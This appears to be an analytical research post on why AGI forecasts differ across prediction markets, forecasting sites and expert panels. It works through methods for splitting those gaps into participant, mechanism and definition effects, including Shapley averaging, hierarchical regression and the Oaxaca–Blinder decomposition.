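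| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | People answering | Advanced AI | People answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 27–32 | 2060 | 32–34 |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 12–15 | 2046 | 23–24 |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 5 | 2046 | 9 |

The 9% is the median of five people's answers, so it is one person's opinion. The larger groups are a better guide, and their answers for 2050 were 25 percentage points apart.

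The tournament didn't hold everything else fixed, because participants discussed their forecasts in teams. On the Bostrom question, the spread of the superforecasters' answers shrank by 42% over the tournament, while the spread among AI experts tripled. One expert changing their mind could have caused most of that increase.

The advanced-AI question allows a rough comparison with Metaculus. It required a two-hour adversarial Turing test, broad question-answering, interview-level programming and Montezuma's Revenge, but no robotics. Hadshar classes these criteria as harder than Metaculus' "weakly general AI" and easier than its "general AI". Some reviews of AGI forecasts treat them as Metaculus' own definition of AGI, and report that superforecasters gave a 25% chance of meeting it by 2048. The difference from Metaculus would come almost entirely from who took part only if the definitions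 were the same.

On 31 October 2022, when the tournament closed, Metaculus had medians of 2028 for the easier event and 2040 for the harder one, "general AI". The tournament's question fell between them in difficulty, so Metaculus forecasters would probably have given it a date between those years. The superforecasters said 2060, at least 20 years later. The difference in definition can't explain this gap, because an easier question than "general AI" should have an earlier date. Differences between the forecasters probably account for most of it, though the tournament also had teams, prizes and a different way of combining answers.

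Superforecaster groups also differ in who belongs to them. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records and a particular interest in AI, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030 in January 2023. It defined AGI as passing an adversarial Turing test, so the 31% isn't directly comparable with the tournament's 1%. But the difference is large enough to suggest that interest in AI matters at least as much as forecasting skill.

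A group's forecast on one AGI question can't be carried over to another. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance that, by 2070, cheap AI could fully substitute for human labour or would have a similarly transformative effect on the economy. Interpolating their forecasts on the Bostrom question gives roughly 40% for the same year. The survey offered no reward for accuracy and had more respondents, but changing the question still seems to have mattered more than changing the group, since experts in the same survey gave 25%, only 12 points more than the superforecasters.

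### How the groups have done since

It's too early to score the AGI forecasts, but many of the same groups' forecasts about nearer milestones have come due. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed 18 months of them. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed that by July.

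The experts sometimes greatly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a late-2025 LEAP survey in which the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026. According to Todd, AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

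The groups often made the same mistake. In the eighth wave, LEAP's experts, superforecasters and public expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete software tasks of up to 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours, respectively, with 80% reliability. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so all three groups expected it to roughly double. The evaluator METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed and sooner than any of the groups had expected. A small participant effect therefore doesn't show that any group is right.

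The differences between groups also change over time, so a participant effect measured in one year is a poor correction for a gap in another. LEAP asked panelists in mid-2025, and again in spring 2026, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity. Among people who answered both times, experts went from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the difference between them by about half in nine months. The gap in AGI forecasts changed even more. Superforecasters' dates were 14 years later than experts' in 2022 and three years earlier in 2026, though the panels and definitions weren't the same.

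### Assigning people to markets and polls at random

The largest experiment on method came from the Good Judgment Project, a university team in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) reports how the project randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a prediction market or to polls, and collected forecasts on 261 geopolitical events. The traders used an order book and competed on play-money earnings. The poll forecasters entered probabilities, alone or in teams, and competed on Brier scores.

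Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* adds that teams had up to 15 members and that the two seasons lasted ten months each. Superforecasters didn't drive the result, because the researchers moved them into a separate group after each season.

Whether the polls or the market was more accurate depended on how the researchers combined the poll answers. The market beat a simple average of the polls in both seasons. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then corrected the combined forecasts for systematic errors. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov says the polls reduced errors by 10–20%. Their biggest advantage came early in long-running questions, where AGI questions are now.

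Random assignment made the groups alike, but the winning polls still differed from the market in several ways. Their members worked together, and the organisers put a lot of effort into the teams. Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi suggest in *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?* that this may have made them more motivated than the traders, who also had no money at stake. So the experiment measured something closer to a combination of mechanism and incentive effects.

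In the tournament's third year, the Good Judgment Project removed most of these differences by asking 535 traders to state a probability before each order. This produced both a market price and stated beliefs from the same people, looking at the same prices. The table shows the average Brier scores on 113 questions, halved to match the scale used earlier. Each row after the simple average adds one step to the rule above it.

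| What was scored | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Stated beliefs, simple average | 0.142 |
| Using only the newest 20% | 0.125 |
| Giving accurate forecasters more weight | 0.109 |
| Pushing the result towards 0% or 100% | 0.105 |

The choice of rule for combining beliefs changed their score by 0.037. That is four times the final difference in score between beliefs and prices, a difference that could have been due to chance. Beliefs did better than prices when the outcome was months away or the gap between buying and selling prices was wide. Both conditions are typical of AGI contracts.

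The experiment also showed that traders' orders didn't always match their stated beliefs. The correlation between order prices and stated beliefs was only 0.66. In 16% of orders, traders offered to buy above their own stated probability or sell below it, sometimes to close a bet that had already paid off.

A simpler design is to survey people and then have the same people trade in a market. *Predicting replicability* (2021) used data of this kind from researchers who forecast whether published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies, and it included only those who had also traded. The participants were therefore the same, but their information could change between the two forecasts, because the markets stayed open for ten days or two weeks after the survey and traders could learn from the prices.

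No newer experiment seems to have repeated the random assignment on a similar scale. Strijbis and colleagues ran a real-money market on 55 geopolitical events in 2023 and 2024, and compared it with polls on identical or very similar questions on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Their market may have been more accurate, although they call the comparison far from conclusive. Because each site had its own users, the comparison can't show whether any advantage came from the market or from its traders.

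All of these studies compare how accurate the forecasts are, not how high the probabilities are. Researchers could also use the Good Judgment Project's data to test whether markets give higher or lower probabilities than polls of similar people.

### Who forecasts AGI on each site

There is little public information about who makes any of the AGI forecasts. Metaculus describes AI, biosecurity, climate change and nuclear risk as its main subjects, so it probably attracts people who already think AI is important. Its AGI forecasters also chose to answer that question. In *ChristianWilliams's Shortform*, Metaculus invited people to take its first user survey in nearly three years and promised to share the results. Such a survey would help most if it could separate AGI forecasters from other respondents.

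More is known about Kalshi's traders, though the evidence comes from election markets. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) analysed Kalshi's trading records for the 2024 US elections and found that 86% of the traders were male and half were under 30. Crane and Strumpf argue that an unrepresentative crowd distorts a price only if some type of person has more than their share of the money and also holds different beliefs. The size of the distortion is that excess share multiplied by the difference in beliefs.

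For example, suppose AI professionals give AGI before 2030 a 50% chance and everyone else gives it 30%. If professionals are 20% of the population but hold 70% of the money in a market, the price will be about 44%, while the population's average belief is 34%. This 10-point distortion equals the 50-point difference between the professionals' share of the money and their share of the population, multiplied by the 20-point difference between the two groups' beliefs.

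In the election markets, the difference in beliefs hardly mattered. People with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and which way they bet was unrelated to the politics of the area where they lived. Most of the money came from strongly Democratic areas, yet 60% of it went on Republican positions. People who made only one trade behaved more like voters, putting 73% of their money on Kamala Harris.

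AGI markets may not correct themselves as well as election markets do. People who expect AGI soon may choose to work in AI for that reason, so the beliefs of people in AI probably differ greatly from those of other people. AGI traders may also wait years to find out whether they were right, while election traders find out within weeks. The finding about election markets also came from heavily traded ones. Kalshi's contracts on 24 House races attracted less than $250,000 in total, and a poll-based model was more accurate than their prices. Polymarket's OpenAI contract had attracted even less by June 2026.

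A platform's typical user may also have little influence on its AGI prices. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) covers more than 3.1 million Polymarket accounts and finds that the top 1% supplied 79% of the money. Only three of the 100 biggest accounts by money were also among the 100 that traded on the most events. Large traders seem to specialise, so the few who set the price of an AGI contract could be quite different from those who bet on elections.

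### Overlap and copying

The participant effect between two sites shrinks when they share users or when users on one site move towards the other site's forecast. Suppose people who use both sites carry 30% of the weight on each and give the same forecast on both. If the remaining users differ by 20 points, the published forecasts will differ by only 14. If everyone on one site then moves a quarter of the way towards the other site's published forecast, the gap will shrink to 10.5 points, about half the original 20-point difference.

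Forecasters can easily copy from another site because the forecasts are public, but the lasting 30-point gap on the Kurzweil–Kapor Turing test shows that copying is far from complete. Nobody seems to have measured how much copying happens on AGI questions. Timestamps could show whether one site's forecasts regularly follow the other's, but the pattern would look much the same if forecasters on one site simply reacted more slowly to the same news.

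AI forecasters could increase the overlap. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), a start-up founder describes an AI that turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament in August 2026. Developers usually build such agents on the same few language models. If agents built on one model forecast AGI on both sites, they might bring the same opinion to each, even if different people own them. Neither article shows that AI agents trade AGI contracts, which tie up money for far longer than most bets.

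Some people may forecast the same AGI question on both Metaculus and Manifold. With their consent, researchers could link their accounts and compare each person's stated probability with the prices at which they buy and sell. People who use both sites may be unusually keen, but this would compare the same people under both methods.

### Reweighting one crowd to resemble another

When two crowds don't overlap, we can estimate what one would forecast if it had the other's mix of people. *Data from the 2023 EA Forum user survey* illustrates this with a sample that is 25% men and 75% women, drawn from a population that is half men and half women. Giving each man's answer a weight of 2 and each woman's a weight of two thirds makes the sample match the population.

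For AGI, the trait might be whether someone works in technology. If 60% of Metaculus forecasters work in technology and give AGI before 2030 a 50% chance on average, while the other 40% give it 25%, the equally weighted average is 40%. If only 20% of another site's users work in technology, we can match that mix by giving each technology worker on Metaculus a weight of 1/3 and everyone else a weight of 2. The average falls to 30%, so this difference between the crowds accounts for 10 percentage points.

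The adjustment makes the estimate less precise because it gives a few people much of the weight. In this example, 100 forecasters provide only about as much precision as 60 equally weighted ones. The method also fails if a type of person is common on one site and absent from the other, since there is nobody to count more heavily.

To separate the effect of who forecasts from the effect of how forecasts are combined using real data, we would need each Metaculus user's forecast on a given day and the same information about the users of both sites. For an exchange, we would also need to know how much money each type of person has in the AGI contract, because one large trader may affect the price more than a thousand small ones. Metaculus already has the individual forecasts, and Kalshi could supply ages, sexes, home areas and trades for its election markets.

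Age and sex may be the wrong traits to weight by, however. In Crane and Strumpf's data, demographics and local politics together explained less than 8% of the variation in which side people bet on. Useful traits for AGI would be closer to the subject, such as a person's job, how closely they follow AI research and how accurate their earlier AI forecasts were. Even then, weighting can't correct for traits the survey didn't measure. LEAP weights its public group to match the US population, but many people in that group were especially engaged participants in earlier studies, and weighting by age or sex doesn't correct for that.

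## Dividing a gap into shares

A table of people and methods shows which numbers we would need to separate the two. The same layout works for platforms and definitions, and with all four cells filled it is enough to divide a gap. Here is an invented example in which two platforms each forecast AGI before 2030 under two definitions:

| | Looser definition | Stricter definition |
|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 40% | 25% |
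| Platform 2 | 30% | 10% |

We can usually see only two opposite corners, because each platform asks its own question. Suppose platform 1 publishes the 40% and platform 2 the 10%. We want to know how much of the 30-percentage-point gap comes from the definitions.

We can get from one corner to the other in two steps. If we stay on platform 1 and change the definition first, the forecast falls from 40% to 25%, a definition effect of 15 points. Moving to platform 2 then lowers it from 25% to 10%, a platform effect of 15 points. But if we change the platform first, the forecast falls from 40% to 30%, a platform effect of 10 points, and changing the definition then lowers it from 30% to 10%, a definition effect of 20 points.

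Both calculations are correct, but their answers differ because the stricter definition lowers the forecast by 15 points on platform 1 and by 20 on platform 2. Statisticians call this five-point difference an interaction. If we start from 40%, changing only the definition lowers the forecast by 15 points and changing only the platform lowers it by 10, which adds up to 25. Changing both lowers it by 30, and we count the extra five points toward whichever change we make second.

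### Averaging the two orders

The usual compromise is to average each effect over the orders. The definition effect is then 17.5 points and the platform effect is 12.5, so each gets half of the interaction. This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation among the people who produced them.

The average is useful when there is no reason to prefer either order, but it doesn't describe any change a platform could make. If platform 1 adopted the stricter definition, its forecast would change by 15 points, not 17.5.

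The method extends to more causes, but the number of cells doubles with each one. Separating the effects of definition, mechanism, participants and incentives would take 16 cells and an average over 24 orders. The shares would also depend on whether we divided the gap in one stage or two. Suppose part of a gap appears only when all four causes change together. The definition gets half of that part if we first divide the gap between definition and platform (the other three causes together), but only a quarter if we treat all four causes equally from the start. Dividing definition from platform first makes more sense for AGI, because we can measure that split with a matched question and nobody has data for the finer one.

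The scale matters as well as the order. These are the definition's shares of the same 30-point gap:

| Scale | Definition changed first | Platform changed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 50% | 67% | 58% |
| Log-odds | 39% | 75% | 57% |

The averages happen to agree here, but the order makes a much bigger difference in log-odds, because the stricter definition halves the odds on platform 1 and divides them by almost four on platform 2. Sometimes the scale alone creates an interaction. If platform 2 gave the stricter definition 17.6% instead of 10%, the definition would halve the odds on both platforms. There would then be no interaction in log-odds, but there would still be one of 2.6 percentage points.

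So "definitions explain 60% of the gap" is an incomplete claim. The share calculated from the four numbers in the first table can be anywhere from 39% to 75%, depending on choices left out of the claim.

Shares also stop making sense when the two effects have opposite signs. In an earlier example, the definition effect was 13 points and the platform effect was −11, which left a gap of 2, so the definition's share would be 650%. In such cases it is better to give both effects in points, without shares.

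### The missing price in early 2025

In early 2025, Kalshi's traders gave a 24% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI that year, and Polymarket's traders gave 27%. Manifold's traders gave a 14% chance of AGI itself before 2026. A natural explanation is that an announcement is easier than the real thing, since OpenAI might claim AGI as a marketing strategy. That could well be true, but the prices don't show it, because half of the table is empty:

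| | OpenAI announces AGI in 2025 | Someone creates and announces AGI before 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | 24% | Unknown |
| Manifold | Unknown | 14% |

If we knew Manifold's price for the announcement, we could change the platform first and then the definition. That one number decides how the 10-point gap divides:

| Manifold's price for the announcement | Platform effect | Definition effect |
|---|---|---|
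| 10% | 14 points | −4 points |
| 14% | 10 points | 0 |
| 19% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 22% | 2 points | 8 points |
| 24% | 0 | 10 points |
| 33% | −9 points | 19 points |

For Polymarket, the platform effect is three points higher in every row and the definition effect is the same. We can't reverse the order, or average the two orders, without the other missing number, which is the price Kalshi's traders would have put on Manifold's question.

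Manifold had markets close to the announcement question. The largest, Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI*, had about 1,800 traders and stood at 22% in a copy from 22 February 2025. It also counted hints, so it wasn't quite the same question. If 22% were the missing price, the definition effect would be 8 of the 10 points. But the same market was at 33% in Manifold's copy from 17 January, which would make the definition effect 19 points and the platform effect −9.

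Another market has closer wording. It asked whether OpenAI or one of its top executives would claim in 2025 to have achieved AGI. Its Manifold page doesn't show a price from early 2025, but it records an undated trade in which somebody bet 500 mana (play money) on NO and moved the price from 23% to 15%. That trade would have changed the split from 1 point for the platform and 9 for the definition to 9 for the platform and 1 for the definition.

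Metaculus asked a broader question, RyanBeck's *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* (2024), which opened in December 2024. The forecast was down to 1% by late November 2025, but the early-2025 forecast should still be visible on the question's chart. That earlier forecast would be an upper limit on the probability Metaculus' forecasters gave to an announcement by OpenAI, because a claim by OpenAI would have counted.

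The gap between Metaculus and Manifold at that time has the same problem. Manifold gave a 47% chance of AGI before 2028, while Metaculus' quartiles for "general AI" imply about 32% by the straight-line method. The criteria could explain the gap, since only Metaculus requires a robot that can build a model car, and robotics then seemed to be further behind than exams and programming. But for the criteria to explain all 15 points, Manifold's traders would have had to give Metaculus' question a probability of about 32%. Manifold's copy of that question displays an average year, so it doesn't show what probability they gave.

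### A fuller table for 2026

For 2026 we can fill three of the four cells. An AI runs Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* market, adding options and clarifying their rules. One option resolves YES if OpenAI officially and publicly announces before 2027 that it has achieved AGI. The statement must come from an authorised representative through a channel such as the company's blog, and OpenAI's own definition of AGI applies. This is close, but not identical, to Kalshi's one-sentence rule.

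| | OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Someone creates and announces AGI before 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | 15% (3 April) | Unknown |
| Polymarket | 14% (May) | Unknown |
| Manifold | 12% (10 March) | 5% (22 February), 3% (9 May) |

Kalshi's prices again come from Solflare. Manifold's probability of AGI itself fell from 5% in the February copy to 3% in the May copy, so it was probably about 4% when Kalshi's contract was at 15%, a gap of 11 points. If we change the platform first, 3 points come from the platform and 8 from the definition. The definition's share is 73% in percentage points and 82% in log-odds.

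The 12% is not very reliable, because only ten people had traded in that market, for a total of about 2,400 mana. The prices for Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were all 10% or 11%, so the traders had hardly distinguished between companies. If a larger crowd on Manifold would have given OpenAI 7%, the split would be 8 points for the platform and 3 for the definition. The exchanges' prices are not much more reliable. When Polymarket's contract stood at 14% in May, its trading volume over the previous 24 hours was ten dollars.

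Still, this is the closest available comparison on one platform between a company's announcement and a test of ability. The 12% and 5% figures are 16 days apart, and the odds of the announcement are 2.6 times the odds of AGI. If both probabilities are right, there was at least a 7% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027 and Manifold's AGI market would still resolve NO.

For 2028, Kalshi gave an announcement 26% and Manifold gave AGI 15%. How we divide this 11-point gap depends on how we apply the previous result to 2028. If the definition again adds 7 points, Manifold's traders would give an announcement 22%, so the definition effect would be 7 points and the platform effect 4. If the definition instead multiplies the odds by 2.6, they would give it 31%. The definition effect would then be 16 points and the platform effect −5, meaning Manifold's traders would be more confident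 about an announcement than Kalshi's. We can't tell from the data which assumption to use, so we don't know the direction of the platform effect.

### Bounds for an empty cell

When a cell is missing, we can often still limit its value using other questions on the same platform. A looser question gives a ceiling, and a stricter one gives a floor. In early 2025, an outright claim by OpenAI would have resolved Manifold's "hint at or claim" market to YES, so a Manifold market on the claim alone should have been priced at 22% or less in late February. Kalshi's price was 24%, so the platform effect is at least 2 points and the definition effect is at most 8.

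Real prices don't stay exactly within such limits. When Gebele and Matthes compare linked markets, they allow for trading costs in both before they treat a price as inconsistent. Neglected play-money markets need some allowance too. With an allowance of three points, the ceiling rises to 25%, and we can no longer conclude that there was a platform effect.

There was no stricter market to provide a floor, so we have to use judgment. Manifold's price for the announcement would equal

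14% + P(only the announcement happens) − P(only AGI happens)

If we assume that OpenAI would announce AGI in at least half of the futures where Manifold's AGI market resolved YES, the last term is at most 7% and the missing price is at least 7%. A price between 7% and 25% would put the definition effect between −7 and 11 points and the platform effect between −1 and 17 points. We therefore can't tell whether changing the definition raised or lowered the forecast.

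That assumption was easier to defend when OpenAI looked like the clear leader. By late 2025, The Information reported, two Manifold markets favoured Google DeepMind to develop AGI first. On Metaculus, 61 forecasters gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 35% chance and OpenAI 21.5%. OpenAI could still make an announcement if a rival succeeded first, but it would be less likely to.

Another way to fill a cell is to use a set of outcomes of which exactly one must happen. Their probabilities should add up to 100%, so a single missing probability is 100% minus the sum of the others. If a market prices every possible year of arrival, adding the prices for the years before a deadline gives the probability of arrival by then. Small errors can add up too. If each of ten years is priced one percentage point too high, the total for the decade is ten points too high. Gebele and Matthes found 1,123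 sets that combine outcomes from different platforms, but the outcomes used to divide a gap should all come from one platform. Otherwise, the platform effect distorts the number used to measure it.

If one exchange's price is missing, we can use the other's price for the same contract, with a margin for the few points that usually separate them. We can't fill the empty Kalshi and Polymarket cells for 2026 this way, because neither exchange has a price for Manifold's question.

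We can still try a range of values for Kalshi. If its traders would have given Manifold's question anything from 3% to 10%, the definition effect, averaged over both orders, is between 6.5 and 10 of the 11 points, which is more than half of the gap. This conclusion therefore depends little on Kalshi's missing price, but it still depends heavily on the opinions of Manifold's ten traders.

### Many questions at once

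A single table depends heavily on a few prices. With many questions, we can estimate the platform effect from all of them together, using a regression on the log-odds of each forecast *p*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = question effect + platform effect + error

Each set of criteria and deadline has a question effect, a number that is the same on every platform. The difference between two questions' effects is their definition effect. The platform effect is a number for each site that stays the same across questions. Forecasts for a question should all be from about the same day, or the effect of news will be counted in one of the other terms.

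The regression works only if shared questions link the platforms. Suppose Metaculus had no question in common with any other site. We could add 1 to its platform effect and subtract 1 from the effect of each of its questions without changing the model's fit, so we couldn't tell whether the platform was more cautious or its questions were harder.

Two platforms can be linked through a third. If Kalshi and Manifold share one question, and Manifold and Metaculus share another, we can compare Kalshi with Metaculus through Manifold. Gebele and Matthes found 1,501 groups of equivalent markets, with a few events on as many as eight platforms. About 8% of Polymarket's events and 2% of Kalshi's had an equivalent elsewhere. The matched events are mostly political, and the data don't include Metaculus or Manifold, so links to those two have to come from other sources, such as the questions a bot copied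 between them.

A chain with few links can produce absurd results. Kalshi's odds that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027 were 1.3 times Manifold's, and Metaculus' odds on the Kurzweil–Kapor Turing test were about five times Manifold's. Together, these ratios imply that Metaculus' odds would be 3.8 times Kalshi's on any question. Kalshi gave a 44% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2030, so Metaculus' forecasters would give the same event 75%.

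Their June forecast for "general AI" before 2030 was 30%. The regression would therefore divide the 14-point gap between Kalshi and Metaculus into a definition effect of 45 points and a platform effect of −31. It would also fit the data perfectly, because it has six forecasts and six unknowns (four questions, and two platforms measured against Manifold). There would be no residuals to show that something is wrong.

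The model's main flaw is that it uses the same platform effect for every question. Metaculus was far above Manifold on the Turing test but roughly level with it on the copied "general AI" question. A single platform effect would average these two gaps and be inaccurate for both questions.

A hierarchical model drops that assumption. It estimates the average difference between each pair of platforms and how much that difference varies from question to question. For example, suppose Metaculus and Manifold share 20 questions about AI, and Metaculus is higher by an average of 0.5 in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.8 across questions. The average difference is then fairly well known, with a 95% range from about 0.15 to 0.85.

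If a new question is at 30% on Manifold, the range for its Metaculus forecast is roughly 12% to 78%. This range allows for the difference between the platforms on that question, which could easily be far from the average difference. Uncertainty about the average alone would give a range of 33% to 50%. Adding hundreds more questions would estimate the average more precisely but barely narrow the wider range, because the difference really does vary from question to question.

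The hierarchical model also adjusts for thin markets by pulling noisy differences toward the average. If one pair of markets shows a difference of 1.6, but the noise in those prices has the same standard deviation as the real variation between questions, the model estimates the true difference at about 1.05, halfway between 1.6 and the average of 0.5. For a pair with heavy trading on both sites, the estimate would stay closer to the observed difference.

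We could replace the question effects with features of the criteria, such as whether they require a robot, an announcement or a Turing test. The model would then estimate the effect of each requirement and could predict the forecast for a question that no platform has asked. This would need far more AGI questions than exist, because there are only a handful of different sets of criteria and almost every question has a unique combination of features.

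### The Oaxaca–Blinder method

Economists face a similar problem when they compare the wages of two groups. One group may earn more because its members have more education, or because employers pay it more for the same education. In 1973 Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a method for separating these two effects. The method divides the gap in average wages into a part explained by differences in characteristics, such as years of schooling, and an unexplained part.

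We could apply this to forecasts by treating each platform as a group and each question as a member of it. Suppose 80% of site A's AI questions are about announcements and the rest are about abilities, while only 20% of site B's are about announcements.

| | Average forecast, announcements | Average forecast, abilities | Average, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 50% | 30% | 46% |
| Site B | 35% | 25% | 27% |

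The gap between the overall averages is 19 points. On site A, announcement questions average 20 points higher than the others. The sites differ by 60 percentage points in how many of their questions are about announcements, so the mix of questions explains 60% of 20, or 12 points. That leaves 7 unexplained. On site B, announcement questions average only 10 points higher. With that figure, the mix explains 6 points and leaves 13 unexplained.

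The shares again depend on the order, as they do in a two-by-two table, and averaging the orders gives 9 points for the mix and 10 for the rest. The advantage of this method is that the two sites don't need to share any identical questions, as long as each has enough questions of every type.

The AGI questions don't meet that condition. Kalshi's AGI contracts are all about announcements, so there is no way to estimate how its traders treat questions about abilities. Metaculus has detailed tests of ability but few questions about announcements. Questions of the same type also have to be similar in other ways. If site A's announcement questions had later deadlines than site B's, the unexplained part of the gap would include the effect of the extra time.

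The method could also compare forecasters instead of questions, which is how economists normally use it. For a single matched question, it would separate the effect of one site having more technology workers from the effect of technology workers forecasting differently on the two sites. This would require each person's forecast and the same background information about forecasters on both platforms. Traders on an exchange would also have to state their probabilities, because their holdings show which side they are on but not how likely they think the event is. The division works for averages, so it would have to be adapted for medians.

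### Checking an attribution

Most explanations of a gap come without a table, but some mistakes are still easy to find. The dates of the prices are the quickest thing to check. Manifold's "hint at or claim" market fell 11 points in five weeks, more than the entire 10-point gap between Kalshi's announcement contract and Manifold's AGI market. Anyone who compared its January price with a February price from another site could have mistaken a change over time for a difference between platforms.

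Some comparisons, such as The Information's between the exchanges and Manifold, change the definition, the platform and the time period at once. The gap cannot be divided until the figures have the same deadline.

Small differences between criteria are harder to notice. Under the rules of the "hint at or claim" market, OpenAI could have triggered a YES without announcing anything, for example by excluding a model from Microsoft's licence on the grounds that it was AGI. Some traders wondered whether OpenAI had already hinted at AGI when it presented o3's results on a benchmark called ARC-AGI. The market's creator had also deleted their account, and one trader complained that people were betting on how a moderator would interpret the creator's intent. Treating this market as equivalent to Kalshi's contract would give a platform effect of 2 points in February 2025. But if the possibility of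 a hint added 8 points to Manifold's price, its price for a plain announcement was 14%, and the platform effect would be 10 points and the definition effect zero.

Anyone dividing a gap into shares should also state how they treat the part they can't explain. People often subtract an estimated definition effect and call the rest the effect of the mechanism, especially when one site is a market and the other is a poll. In the 2026 table, this would credit Kalshi's order book with adding 3 points compared with Manifold's automated market maker, even though the two prices were 24 days apart, the sites have different users, and only ten people had traded on Manifold's side. Kalshi's price of 15 cents was also within the range of stable prices for a trader who believed the probability was 13%. Until someone applies both trading rules to the same people's beliefs, the 3 points can only be called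 a platform effect mixed with measurement error.
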